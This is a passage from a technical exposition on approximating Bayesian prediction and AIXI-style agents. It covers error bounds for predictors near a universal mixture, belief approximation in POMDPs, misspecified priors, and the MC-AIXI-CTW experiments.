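The average squared distance of a set of numbers from any given number equals their average squared distance from their mean, plus the squared distance between the mean and the given number. At any history, the mixture's prediction is the mean of the candidates' predictions, weighted by their posterior weights. In the two-candidate example, after three 1s, candidate A has weight 0.448 and assigns probability 0.811 to another 1, the coin assigns 0.5, and the mixture assigns 0.639. The candidates' average squared distance from the mixture's prediction is 0.0239. Their average squared distance from a prediction of 0.7 is larger by 0.061² ≈ 0.0037, which makes it 0.0276. Summing this equality over percepts, histories and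 steps gives the identity.

Wakayama and Suzuki (*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, 2025) apply the same split, which they call classical, to networks that learn a task from examples in their input. They describe one part as the network's distance from the ideal Bayesian predictor and the other as uncertainty about the task that no predictor could avoid.

The spoiled predictor is consistent with the identity because its extra error of 536.5 occurs in one of the 2^30 environments, which adds 0.0000005 to the average. The squared distance between ξ and ρ, summed along each environment's own histories, averages at most 0.69 millionths across environments, so it can reach 1 or more in at most 744 of them.

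Averaging the single-environment bounds gives a weaker result. Each environment contributes its weight w_μ times its bound η/w_μ, which is η, so the total is η times the number of environments. This total is about 1,074 in the example and infinite for an infinite class.

Li and Teng suggest that this contrast helps explain why learned predictors perform so well in tests that combine results from many tasks. They also connect it with knowledge distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one. Other researchers had found that the smaller model can improve on average while getting worse on rare classes of data. The theorem allows for this pattern, but it doesn't establish that the failures of actual models have this cause.

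The average result holds for squared error and for KL divergence, where the average excess is exactly D_n(ξ‖ρ). It fails for squared Hellinger error, the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. In Li and Teng's counterexample, one environment always prints 1 and has weight 3/4, and another always prints 0 and has weight 1/4. Only the first bit is uncertain. The mixture gives a 1 probability 0.75 and has an average squared Hellinger error of 0.451, but a predictor that gives it probability 0.9 has an average error of only 0.419.

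Because the mixture does not minimise Hellinger error, a small deviation from it in the wrong direction can increase that error by much more than the divergence. Lowering the predicted probability from 0.75 to 0.74 produces a divergence of 0.00038 bits and an excess Hellinger error of 0.0037, about ten times as large. For a deviation a tenth of that size, the excess is nearly a hundred times the divergence. The excess shrinks only as fast as √η, so no constant multiple of η can bound it. The guarantee for single environments, by contrast, covers Hellinger error as well.

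### When the test environments come from a different prior

Suppose training draws environments from a prior w, but the test draws them from w′, and no environment is more than C times as probable under w′ as under w. Let ξ′ be the mixture for the test prior. By the same triangle argument as before, the average excess error of ρ over ξ′ is at most

(ln 2) × ( √log₂ C + √(Cη) )²

This formula reduces to the average-case bound when C = 1, and to the single-environment bound when the test consists of one environment μ, since C is then 1/w_μ.

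A family of environments can be safe even if each member is extremely rare. In the example, 1 in 1,024 environments has a prefix that starts with ten zeros. For a test drawn only from this family, C is 1,024 and the average excess is at most 7.1. Even the exact mixture makes an error of 5 on those ten bits, which ξ′ predicts perfectly, so most of the 7.1 is not due to approximation. With η at one millionth, the approximation term exceeds the other term only when C is above about 25 million.

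A designer who knows which environments matter can therefore give them more weight in training. If one per cent of the training sequences come from the environment where ρ predicted badly, C falls to 100 and the limit on the error there falls from 1,014 to 4.6, assuming that training brings the predictor within a millionth of a bit of the new mixture. Li and Teng take the result as support for adding real-world data to sequences generated by universal Turing machines.

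The same formula applies to fine-tuning, where a trained predictor continues training on new tasks and can forget old ones. Mixing old data into the new material limits the average excess on both. When nine tenths of the mix is new and η is one millionth, the bound on the average excess is 0.11 for the new tasks and 2.3 for the old ones. With equal shares, it is about 0.7 for each.

Changing the universal machine also changes the prior. If the complexity of every environment differs by at most c bits between two machines, C can be as large as 4^c, with one factor of 2^c from the different program lengths and another from rescaling the weights to add up to one. The bound on the average excess is then of order c + 4^c η. The first term applies even to the exact mixture, and the second comes from the approximation's divergence from it. With η at one millionth, the second term is about 1 for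 c = 10 and over a million for c = 20.

### No computable predictor stays close forever

The theorem and the diagonal argument together imply that no computable predictor satisfies the theorem's condition with a finite η over an infinite horizon. Let ρ be any computable predictor. Its diagonal sequence is computable, so the environment that prints it belongs to the full class and has some positive weight w_μ. The squared error of ρ in this environment grows without limit. If D(ξ‖ρ) were finite over an infinite horizon, the bound for single environments would keep that error finite. So every computable predictor has infinite divergence from the full mixture.

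The growth can be extremely slow. In the diagonal environment, ρ loses at least one bit at every step, so the theorem implies

D_n(ξ‖ρ) ≥ w_μ × ( 0.63 n − log₂(1/w_μ) )

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that the diagonal sequence of a deterministic predictor takes only a constant number of bits more to describe than the predictor itself, and noted that a similar construction works for probabilistic predictors. If ρ has a program of 10,000 bits, w_μ may be around 2^(−10,100), and this lower limit stays negligible for any sequence anyone could observe.

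For computable predictors, the theorem is therefore useful at a fixed horizon n, where all the bounds hold with D_n(ξ‖ρ) in place of D(ξ‖ρ). There are only finitely many sequences of length n, so a predictor can use a finite table of the mixture's probabilities, and writing them to enough decimal places brings η arbitrarily close to zero. But no single program can produce such a table for every horizon and every accuracy, because the mixture is not computable.

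Even at a fixed horizon, η may not be small, because it measures the divergence over whole sequences, which usually grows with their length. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points this out for language models. In its experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence after training was proportional to sequence length. If the divergence is 0.01 bits per symbol, η is 10 for a sequence of 1,000 symbols. The predictor's average excess squared error over the whole sequence is then at most 6.9, which is still good. But for a single environment with a prior weight below about 0.004, the bound guarantees nothing, because it exceeds 2,000, the largest squared error any predictor could make in 1,000 steps.

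Chen and colleagues also note that one generally cannot estimate the KL divergence, because it depends on the unknown true probabilities. Log-loss is measurable, but it includes the unpredictability of the data.

### Learning from finitely many sequences

The condition on η concerns expected log-loss over all possible sequences, while a real learner minimises its log-loss on a sample. Li and Teng consider m training sequences of length n, drawn independently from ξ. They also allow the best predictor the model can represent to have a divergence η_rep from the mixture, and training to end with a loss up to η_opt above the lowest possible on the sample. They prove that the probability that the trained predictor's divergence from the mixture is noticeably greater than η_rep + η_opt falls exponentially as m grows.

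The expected divergence may nevertheless be infinite for every m. In their example, the data are tosses of a fair coin, and the learner can choose only between a predictor that gives a 1 probability 1/4 and one that gives it probability zero. With probability 2^(−m), the sample contains no 1s and the learner chooses the second predictor. That predictor's divergence is infinite, so the expected divergence is infinite however small 2^(−m) is. Giving probability zero to a possible event can happen quite often when the event is rare. Chen and colleagues describe a learner that estimates the probability of an event by its frequency in the sample. If the true probability is one per cent, 100 examples contain no such event 37 per cent of the time, and the learner then gives the event probability zero.

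Squared error avoids the problem because it can never exceed 2n. Li and Teng show that all their main bounds still hold, with somewhat different constants, if one assumes only that the squared distance S_n(ξ, ρ) is at most η. The expected value of this distance for the trained predictor is at most

η_rep + η_opt + C n e^(−cm)

so the average excess error has the same limit. Here C and c are positive constants that depend on the mixture and on n.

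The exponential decline can be very slow, because c can be extremely small. In the proof, c is proportional to the square of the probability of the least likely possible sequence. For the class with 30-bit prefixes, that square is 2^(−60), and the bound on the probability of failure drops below one only after more than 10^19 training sequences, even though there are only about a billion different sequences to learn. A better proof might need far fewer examples, but this one does not explain why training works with realistic amounts of data. It also assumes that training and test sequences have the same length, and Li and Teng leave longer test sequences as an open problem.

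### Two ways to protect rare environments

Since the danger comes from controlling only one overall average, Li and Teng propose two training objectives that pay more attention to rare cases.

One can divide the environments into categories and train the predictor to minimise its excess log-loss in the worst category instead of its average over all environments. If the predictor's divergence from the mixture of category j is at most η_j, its average excess error within that category is at most (ln 2) η_j, however rare the category is. Training requires category labels, but the finished predictor does not need them.

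The values of η_j cannot all be close to zero, because the predictor has to work out from the data which category the environment is in. With g categories, an equally weighted average of their mixtures has a divergence of at most log₂ g bits from each. If every one of the 2^30 environments in the example is its own category, the lowest possible worst-case divergence is 30 bits, which gives Solomonoff's bound of 20.8. Exceeding this minimum by a millionth of a bit adds less than a millionth to the bound, whereas the usual objective would allow an extra error of 536. The class of all computable environments cannot be divided this way, because the minimum would be infinite, and with larger categories the guarantee holds only on average over the environments in each category.

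The other objective needs no labels. It minimises the average of the log-loss of a whole sequence raised to a power p of at least 2:

E_ξ[ ( −log₂ ρ(x) )^p ]

Raising the loss to a power penalizes a long run of bad predictions in one environment more than the same number spread over many. In the example with p = 2, the loss is 30 bits on an unspoiled sequence and 30 + N bits on a sequence with N spoiled predictions, so the objective rises by ((30 + N)² − 30²)/2^30. A tolerance of one millionth now allows only 14 spoiled predictions, which add 7 to the squared error.

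In general, if ρ comes within η of the minimum of this objective, its total squared error in environment μ is at most a constant times

log(1/w_μ) + log(n + 1) + (η/w_μ)^(1/p)

In the example, with p = 2 and a horizon of 1,103 steps, the constants in the proof give a limit of about 51, compared with 1,014 for the usual objective.

The improvement has two drawbacks. The bound grows with the horizon, and a predictor other than the mixture generally minimizes the objective. For example, suppose one environment prints only 1s and the other only 0s, with weights of 3/4 and 1/4. Perfect training with p = 2 then leads to a predictor that gives an initial 1 a probability of 0.61, while the mixture gives it 0.75.

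## Errors in beliefs about hidden states, and in the actions based on them

The approximations so far simplify the class of environments or the average over it. They still require the learner to calculate the probability that each candidate environment gives to the next percept. In an environment with many hidden states, this calculation takes too much computation, so the learner must also approximate its belief about the hidden state. An agent that acts on this approximate belief can lose a lot of reward through an error that would seem harmless in a prediction.

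### The cost of an exact belief

A belief over n hidden states consists of n probabilities, and updating it takes up to n² multiplications per step. n grows exponentially with the number of components the state describes. Twenty components that can each be on or off give about a million states, so one update may take a trillion multiplications.

The exact belief can't be computed piece by piece, even when the components barely affect each other. Boyen and Koller (2013) explain why in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, a paper first presented in 1998. In their example, each component directly influences only a few others, and all of them start out independent. By the third step they all depend on one another, and observations make this happen sooner, so the exact belief no longer splits into smaller pieces.

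Choosing actions is harder still. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*, cite a proof that planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. All this assumes a single POMDP whose probabilities the agent knows. If the agent does not know them, its belief must also cover the possible transition counts, and with only two hidden states there may be two million combinations after 20 steps.

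### Factored beliefs

Boyen and Koller address this by dividing the components into groups and keeping a separate belief for each group. After every update, the learner calculates the probabilities within each group and treats the groups as independent. For traffic on a motorway, it might keep one belief per vehicle.

A factored belief discards the correlations between groups of variables. Suppose two hidden switches are either both on or both off, with probability 1/2 each. A factored belief gives each switch probability 1/2 of being on, so it gives each of the four combinations probability 1/4. The KL divergence from the exact belief to the factored one is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the agent then sees that the first switch is on, the exact belief gives the second switch probability 1 of being on, while the factored belief still gives it probability 1/2.

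The learner makes an error of this kind at every step and uses the resulting belief in the next update, so after thousands of steps the belief might be worthless.

### Why old errors fade

Boyen and Koller proved that random transitions prevent this. Take two hidden states i and k, and compare the probabilities of where the environment goes next from each. The overlap of these two distributions is the probability on which they agree. The mixing rate κ is the smallest overlap for any pair of states:

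κ = min_{i,k} Σ_{s′} min( T(s′ | i), T(s′ | k) )

In candidate A from the first section, a high state is followed by high with probability 0.9 and low with probability 0.1. These probabilities are reversed for a low state, so κ = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

The proof splits each transition into two stages. The first stage discards the current state with probability κ and otherwise keeps it. The second stage draws the next state. If the current state was discarded, the draw doesn't depend on it, and if it was kept, the draw uses the rest of the transition probabilities. Two different beliefs agree about the discarded case, so the first stage multiplies their divergence by 1 − κ, and the second stage cannot increase it. Conditioning on the new percept doesn't increase the divergence either, on average over the possible percepts.

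Suppose each simplification of the belief adds at most ε to its divergence from the exact one. The newest error counts in full, the one before it has shrunk by the factor 1 − κ, and so on. The expected total is therefore at most

ε + (1 − κ)ε + (1 − κ)²ε + … = ε/κ

For candidate A, the error averaged over percept sequences is at most 5ε, however many steps have passed. The error after a very unlikely sequence can be much larger, but the contraction applies to errors of any size, so even a large error fades over the following steps.

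### When errors do not fade

The limit becomes useless as transitions become more predictable. If the state of candidate A stayed the same with probability 0.999, κ would be 0.002 and the limit would be 500ε. A deterministic transition has a mixing rate of zero unless it sends every state to the same successor. When the rate is zero, errors need not grow, but there is no randomness in the transitions to remove them, so any correction has to come from the percepts.

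The mixing rate also depends on how one describes the environment. Armstrong's construction turns candidate A into a POMDP whose only randomness is in the initial state. This POMDP gives the same predictions as A, but its mixing rate is zero.

For a learner, the most important case is uncertainty about the environment itself. The first section treated the true environment as a part of the hidden state that never changes. Two pairs (ν, s) with different environments ν can therefore never lead to the same successor, so the mixing rate of the combined POMDP is zero. The contraction theorem shows that old errors about the current state s fade, but not that errors about the true environment do.

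The mixing rate can also be very small in a system with many components that each mix well. Suppose 20 binary components flip independently, each with probability 0.05 per step. Each has a mixing rate of 0.1, but the rate for the whole system is at most 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If one belief puts all its probability on every component being 0 and another puts it all on every component being 1, a single step barely reduces the difference between them, because many components would have to flip at once.

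A factored belief avoids this problem. Boyen and Koller proved that if the components are independent and the approximate belief treats them as independent, the system contracts at the rate of its slowest component, here 0.1, whatever correlations the other belief contains. If each component depends on at most r others and influences at most q, the guaranteed rate is (κ/r)^q, where κ is now the lowest rate of any component. With κ = 0.1 and r = q = 2, the guaranteed rate is 0.0025. It falls as q grows because a component's value would have to stop affecting every component it influences.

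The method was tested on a model of motorway traffic with ten hidden variables, which fall roughly into two groups of five. Using these groups cut the time for an update from 1.72 seconds to 0.11, and the error did not grow over 1,000 steps. Other groupings did worse.

| Grouping | Average KL divergence | Guaranteed contraction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 5 | 0.0006 | 4 × 10^(−8) |
| 3 + 2 + 4 + 1 | 0.015 | 7 × 10^(−8) |
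| 3 + 3 + 4, ignoring the structure | 0.13 | 4 × 10^(−10) |

The guaranteed rates are far too pessimistic. For the first grouping, the theorem allows a total error 25 million times the error of one step. Boyen and Koller found that observations usually reduced the error considerably, whereas their theorem establishes only that observations do not increase it on average. The theory was more useful for comparing groupings, since it correctly identified the third as the worst.

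### Short memory windows

A simpler method is to start from a fixed belief k steps ago and update it using only the last k actions and percepts. The only error is in the starting belief, and the contraction theorem limits how much of that error remains. With candidate A and a starting belief of one half for each state, the initial divergence is at most ln 2. After 20 steps, the expected divergence is at most 0.8^20 × 0.69, or about 0.008 nats.

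A window of recent steps is not enough if something important happened before it began. An environment might display a code at the first step and ask for it at step 100. The code is a hidden state that never changes, but an agent that remembers only the previous 50 steps has to guess it, and so does one that remembers 98.

A window of recent percepts also limits what the agent can learn about its environment. Suppose two candidate environments are coins that land on 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6. Each 1 multiplies the odds for the second coin by 1.2, so a window of 20 percepts can multiply them by at most about 38, even if the agent has already seen a million percepts.

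### When the probabilities are unknown

Ross and colleagues call their model from the first section, in which the counts are part of the hidden state, a Bayes-adaptive POMDP. If the counts for a transition are 3 out of 5, its estimated probability is 0.6. The counts have no upper limit, so the POMDP has infinitely many states even when the original environment has only two.

The finite version relies on the fact that one more observation changes an estimated probability very little when the counts are large. One more success raises 3 out of 5 to 4 out of 6, or from 0.6 to 0.67, but it raises 3,000 out of 5,000 only to 0.60008. When the counts exceed some cap, the agent can therefore scale them back to it, keeping their proportions nearly the same, with little effect on the value of any plan.

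Let γ be the discount factor by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay. Ross and colleagues calculate a cap for which the scaling changes the value of any plan by less than ε. Because the agent may scale the counts again at every later step, the errors can add up to ε/(1 − γ). The policy that is best in the finite version then loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)

compared with the best policy for the full model. This comparison is with an exact Bayesian learner that has the same prior, and not with an agent that already knows its environment.

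The cap can be very large. With two hidden states, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.95, the agent can earn at most 20. Keeping the loss below 1 requires ε = 0.025, which sets the cap at about 3.5 million counts for each state and action. Each state and action then has about six trillion possible pairs of transition counts. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the finite POMDP may be intractable even in small problems.

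### Particle sets

In practice, they instead keep a limited number K of hypotheses, called particles, each consisting of a hidden state and a set of counts. They compare three ways of choosing them:

- Monte Carlo filtering draws the particles at random according to their probabilities.
- The second method calculates the full update and keeps the K most probable hypotheses.
- The third also considers value. It starts with the most probable hypothesis and adds others that are both probable and likely to change the value of the agent's plans.

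All three discard hypotheses. In the two-candidate example, the belief after three 1s was 0.552 for the coin, 0.441 for "A, high" and 0.007 for "A, low". If the learner keeps only the two most probable, the probabilities change by about 0.013 in total. Ross and colleagues prove that the value of the belief changes by at most this total times R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest absolute reward. For R = 1 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 0.27.

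This small error soon disappears, because "A, high" can move to "A, low" at the next step. But a learner with only one particle would keep the coin and lose candidate A for good, whatever it observed later. Random sampling can also lose a hypothesis for good. One with probability 0.01 is missing from 64 random particles 53 per cent of the time.

The experiments support this. In the Tiger problem, an agent listens at two doors and tries to open the one without a tiger behind it. Its prior put the accuracy of its hearing at 62.5 per cent, but the true accuracy was 85 per cent. Both methods that select particles deliberately did well with two particles and beat random sampling with 64. In a task where a robot had to follow one of two people with different habits, random sampling with 64 particles did not improve on the prior, while the third method did best with only 16. In another task, where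 a robot collects rocks, keeping the most probable hypotheses worked better than the third method, so neither is best in general.

### Learned summaries

A recurrent neural network instead compresses the history into a list of numbers, which it updates after each percept and uses to choose actions. It discards information that did not help in training, and that information may not correspond to any particular hidden state or period. In 2020, Subramanian and colleagues knew of no guarantee for such networks, and they worked out conditions under which a summary of the history has one.

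An information state is an exact summary of the history. Together with any action, it determines the expected reward and the probabilities of the next information state. The whole history and the belief are both information states, but a much smaller summary may be enough. For a machine that wears out at random and whose condition the agent can see only by inspecting it, the condition at the last inspection and the time since then are enough. An information state need not predict the percepts. For example, the agent can ignore a television showing random pictures that never affect the reward, whereas a predictor trained on log-loss has to model the pictures.

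An approximate information state meets both conditions with small errors. The predicted reward is off by at most ε, and the predicted distribution of the next summary is within δ of the true one. We can measure the second error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the agent plans with these predictions, its error about the value at step t is at most

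α_t = ε + δ × (range of possible values from step t + 1) + α_{t+1}

The first term is the error in the current reward. The second arises because the agent expects the wrong mixture of next summaries, and the third is the error in the values it assigns to those summaries. After the last step, the error is zero. With rewards between 0 and 1 and 20 steps, the total is 20ε + 190δ. The resulting policy loses at most twice this much reward, or 0.42 out of a possible 20 when ε and δ are both 0.001.

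Errors about the next summary matter more because each can affect all later rewards, so their contribution grows with the square of the horizon. With discounting, the corresponding bound on the loss is

2ε/(1 − γ) + 2γδ/(1 − γ)²

The framework also improves some older results. Suppose the probabilities in an agent's beliefs are off by at most ε in total, γ = 0.95, and rewards are at most 1 in absolute value. A 2019 bound by François-Lavet and colleagues then limits the loss to 16,000ε, which Subramanian and colleagues reduce to 2,320ε. Even with the tighter bound, guaranteeing a loss of at most 2.3 requires an ε of about 0.001. With ten hidden states, an agent can achieve that by rounding its probabilities to multiples of 1/5,000, which still leaves about 5 × 10^27 possible beliefs.

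*Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) extends the idea to agents that plan for the worst case instead of the average, and again bounds the loss. The paper describes its learning experiment as a toy problem.

### From prediction error to lost reward

A similar argument applies to any approximate model, whether or not it uses hidden states. Let μ be the true environment and ν the agent's model, and fix a policy π and a horizon of H steps. Under π, μ and ν define probability distributions P_μ^π and P_ν^π over complete histories. Suppose these distributions are within ε of each other in total variation.

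Every history h has a return G(h), the sum of its rewards, and the value of the policy is its expected return. The two values differ by

V_μ(π) − V_ν(π) = Σ_h ( P_μ^π(h) − P_ν^π(h) ) × G(h)

Subtracting the lowest possible return from every G(h) doesn't change this sum, because the differences in probability add up to zero. The positive differences add up to at most ε, and each now multiplies a number between zero and R, the range of returns. The value in μ is therefore at most εR higher than in ν. By the same argument with μ and ν exchanged, the value in ν is at most εR higher than in μ.

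Now suppose this holds for every policy. Let π* be the best policy in the true environment and π̂ the best in the model, which is the one the agent chooses. Then

V_μ(π*) ≤ V_ν(π*) + εR ≤ V_ν(π̂) + εR ≤ V_μ(π̂) + 2εR

The first and last steps use the bound just derived, and the middle step holds because π̂ is the best policy in the model. So the agent loses at most 2εR. The factor of two is necessary because the model's estimate may be εR too low for the best policy and εR too high for another. With 100 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.01, the agent loses at most 2 of a possible 100 in total reward.

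Another form of Pinsker's inequality connects this with the bounds on prediction. It limits the total variation to at most √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence in nats. For the inequality to guarantee a total variation of at most 0.01, the divergence over the whole history must be at most 0.0002 nats. A predictor with a divergence of 0.01 nats at each step would look excellent by most standards, but over 100 steps D is 1 and the inequality gives 0.71. The limit on the loss is then 1.41R, which is too large to be informative.

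### Histories the agent has not visited

Accuracy for every policy is a much stronger condition than accuracy on the data. In the earlier two-button examples, an agent that always pressed left could predict its rewards perfectly, making ε zero for its own policy, and still be badly wrong about the right button. If the model underrates the right button, the first step of the derivation fails. If the model overrates it, the last step fails, but the agent then presses right and can correct the model, unless the button leads to a trap.

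Collecting data with random actions helps only over short horizons. If the agent presses one of two buttons at random for ten steps, each sequence of presses has probability 1/1,024. Another policy may choose one of those sequences with certainty, so the total variation under that policy can be up to 1,024 times as large as under the random policy. Over 20 steps, the factor exceeds a million. It resembles the factor 1/w_μ from the previous section, but comes from rare actions instead of rare environments.

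In a rock-collecting task used by Ross and colleagues, a robot that kept the most probable hypotheses earned as much after about 50 episodes as one that knew its sensor's accuracy from the start, and its beliefs about the rocks were nearly the same. But Ross and colleagues measured the error only along the paths the robot took, and they caution that the robot's model may be wrong about situations its policy does not lead to.

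### Acting on the wrong prior

The prior can be another source of error in the agent's beliefs. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study this for Thompson sampling. Nature draws an environment from a true prior w, but the agent uses a different prior w′. In their version, the agent draws a new environment from its posterior at every step. They prove that over H steps its expected total reward differs from that of a Thompson sampler with the correct prior by at most

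2H² × TV(w, w′) × B

where TV is the total variation and B is the largest difference in mean reward between two actions.

The H² comes from multiplying two bounds that are each proportional to H. Suppose both samplers run in the same environment, with the same random draws wherever possible. As long as their histories agree, their posteriors differ by at most 2 TV(w, w′) on average, so this also bounds the probability that they choose different actions at the next step. Over H steps, the probability that they ever separate is at most 2H × TV(w, w′). Once they have separated, the loss is at most B per remaining step, and so at most HB in total.

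Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that, for the worst priors, this limit can't be improved by more than a constant factor. The argument depends on the agent choosing its actions from a fixed number of samples. An agent that draws n samples at each step is up to n times as sensitive to changes in its prior as one that draws a single sample. For other agents there may be no such limit. For example, an agent that presses a certain button whenever its prior gives that button any probability of being best can change its behaviour completely when the prior changes by one part in a billion.

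An exact Bayesian planner, which maximises expected reward under its prior, is less sensitive to changes in the prior weights than the Thompson sampler. The two mixtures contain the same environments and differ only in their weights, so under any policy their distributions over histories differ by at most TV(w, w′). By the derivation above, the planner's average loss is at most 2 TV(w, w′) times the range of returns, a limit that grows only in proportion to H. The table compares the limits for the planner and the sampler when the total variation is 0.001 and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

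| Steps | Limit for Thompson sampling | Limit for the exact planner | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 1,000 |

At 1,000 steps, the bound for Thompson sampling exceeds the highest possible reward. But over such long periods, data can make up for a poor prior. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that for very long horizons, the prior only needs to give the true environment some small probability. Their bound is meant for short tasks, such as a news site that can recommend only a few articles before a visitor leaves. Ross and colleagues saw data overcome a poor prior in a robot that started with a strong prior that its sensor was wrong only one time in 17. The robot earned little at first, but did nearly as well as possible after about 80 episodes.

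Both limits are averages over environments drawn from the true prior, and the result in a single environment can be much worse. In the earlier two-button example, where the left button gives 0.45, suppose the true prior assigns the generous program probability 1/65, while the planner's prior assigns it 1/129. The planner never tries the right button. On a scale where the highest possible value is 1, it loses 0.004 on average, but 0.55 if the generous program is the true one.

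## Experiments with agents that learn over a smaller class

Bounds on lost reward are often larger than all the reward an agent could earn, so they are little help in predicting how an approximate agent will do on a particular task. To find out, researchers have built agents that keep AIXI's two parts, a Bayesian mixture for prediction and a search over future actions, but use a class of environments that a computer can handle. The first substantial one was MC-AIXI-CTW, developed between 2009 and 2011. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) gives the fullest account of it. Later agents of this kind build on it, and a paper from 2026 still uses it for comparison.

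### Context tree weighting

The agent learns with context tree weighting (CTW), a method from data compression that Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. How far back a tree looks can depend on what it finds. One tree might look only at the last bit if that was a 1, and at the last two if it was a 0. This tree has three contexts: histories ending in 1, in 10 and in 00. Each context has its own coin of unknown bias. After a zeros and b ones in a context, the estimated probability that the next bit there is a 1 is

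(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

The prior favours small trees. Each tree has a binary code, which lists its nodes in a fixed order, with 1 where the tree branches and 0 where it stops. Nodes at the maximum depth D are left out because the tree always stops there. A tree with a code of length L has prior weight 2^(−L). With D = 2 there are five trees. The tree without memory has the code 0 and a weight of 1/2, and the other four have three-bit codes and a weight of 1/8 each. The Solomonoff prior similarly gives shorter programs more weight.

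There are 458,330 trees of depth up to 5. At depth 96, which Veness and colleagues used for several tasks, the number of trees has about 10^28 digits. CTW calculates the exact average over all of them without listing any. For every context n, it keeps KT_n, the probability of the bits seen in that context if a single coin produced them. Starting from the longest contexts, where P_n = KT_n, it works back to the empty context with the rule

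P_n = ½ KT_n + ½ P_{n0} × P_{n1}

The contexts n0 and n1 look one bit further back than n. The first term covers trees that stop at n, and the second covers trees that branch there. Multiplying out the formula for the empty context gives one term for every tree, weighted by that tree's prior. A new bit changes the values only for contexts that match the current history, and there are 97 of these when D = 96.

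CTW easily learns the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., which a learner with nine coins could never predict. With D = 1 there are two trees, one without memory and one that conditions on the last bit. Given the first 0, the next eight bits contain four 1s and four 0s. The tree without memory uses only these totals and gives the eight bits a probability of 0.0011. The other tree counts the bits after a 0 separately from the bits after a 1. It finds only 1s after a 0 and only 0s after a 1, so it gives the eight bits a probability of 0.273 × 0.273 = 0.075. Its posterior weight is then 0.986, and the mixture gives the next 1 a probability of 0.894.

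An agent's history is a string of bits that encodes its actions, observations and rewards. CTW uses the action bits as context but does not predict them. In the version that Veness and colleagues tested, each bit of the percept has its own set of trees. Because CTW computes its average over trees exactly, it can't lose a hypothesis by chance, as a learner with randomly drawn particles can. CTW also became a benchmark for neural networks.

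If the true environment is a tree within the depth limit, the total squared error grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For one-bit percepts and a tree with eight contexts, the bound is about 63 after a million steps, and each doubling of the steps adds less than 3. The bound keeps growing because the learner must estimate the biases, which can take any value between 0 and 1.

Many environments with short programs need enormous trees. Suppose a reward arrives on every hundredth step and nothing else ever changes. A program for this is a few lines long, but a tree has to cover about a hundred steps of history, or about 300 bits at three bits per step.

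### Searching simulated futures

The work needed to calculate AIXI's alternating maxima and sums grows exponentially with the number of steps planned. MC-AIXI-CTW instead uses an algorithm called ρUCT, which simulates futures with the agent's own model and gradually builds a tree of histories. Each simulation follows the tree until it reaches a history that is not yet in it, adds that history, and chooses random actions up to the horizon. The total reward then updates the average for every history along the path.

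Within the tree, the search chooses the action with the highest value of

(average reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1) + C √( ln T / T_a )

where T is the number of visits to the history so far, T_a is the number of times the search tried action a there, and C is a constant. For example, with C = 1, an action with an average of 0.6 after 90 trials scores 0.83. Another with an average of 0.5 after 10 trials scores 1.18, so the search tries it next. With enough simulations, the estimates converge to the exact values for the model and horizon.

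The simulations include what the agent would learn, so in principle the search can recommend an action to gain information, as AIXI would. But this works only if the information leads to more reward within the horizon, which was between 2 and 12 steps. Veness and colleagues therefore added random exploration during training. In the Tiger task, the agent started by choosing 99 per cent of its actions at random, and this share halved about every 6,900 steps. Because of this added exploration, the experiments do not test whether Bayesian planning explores enough by itself.

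### Scores against the best possible

After training, Veness and colleagues switched exploration off and measured the average reward over 5,000 steps. In seven of their tasks, one can compare the result with the best possible score or a limit on it:

- In the corridor, four cells look identical, and reaching the third gives a reward of 1.
- The 4 × 4 grid is a larger version, with the reward in a corner. The agent then restarts in a random cell.
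- In biased rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that it repeats rock after winning with it.
- In Tiger, listening costs 1 and is right 85 per cent of the time. Opening the door with the gold gives 10, and opening the other costs 100.
- Extended Tiger gives 30 for the gold, but the agent can listen only while sitting and must stand up before it opens a door.
- Kuhn poker uses three cards, and the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy.
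- In noughts and crosses, the opponent moves at random. A win gives 2, a draw 1, and an illegal move costs 3.

The agent knows none of these rules, whereas in Ross and colleagues' version of Tiger the agent knew everything except how reliable its hearing was.

| Task | Steps of training | Simulations per action | Score | Score with one-step search | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
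| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 | 4.8 to 5.0 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.056 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 | below 0.67 |

The optimum for Kuhn poker, 1/18 per round, is a known result. The others follow from the rules. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best plan is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then play paper. Scissors breaks even on average. Paper is then certain to win, and it is played in a quarter of all rounds. In Tiger, the best plan is to listen until one door has two more reports than the other. The measured 1.12 is above the optimum only because an average over 5,000 steps of this game is uncertain by about 0.14.

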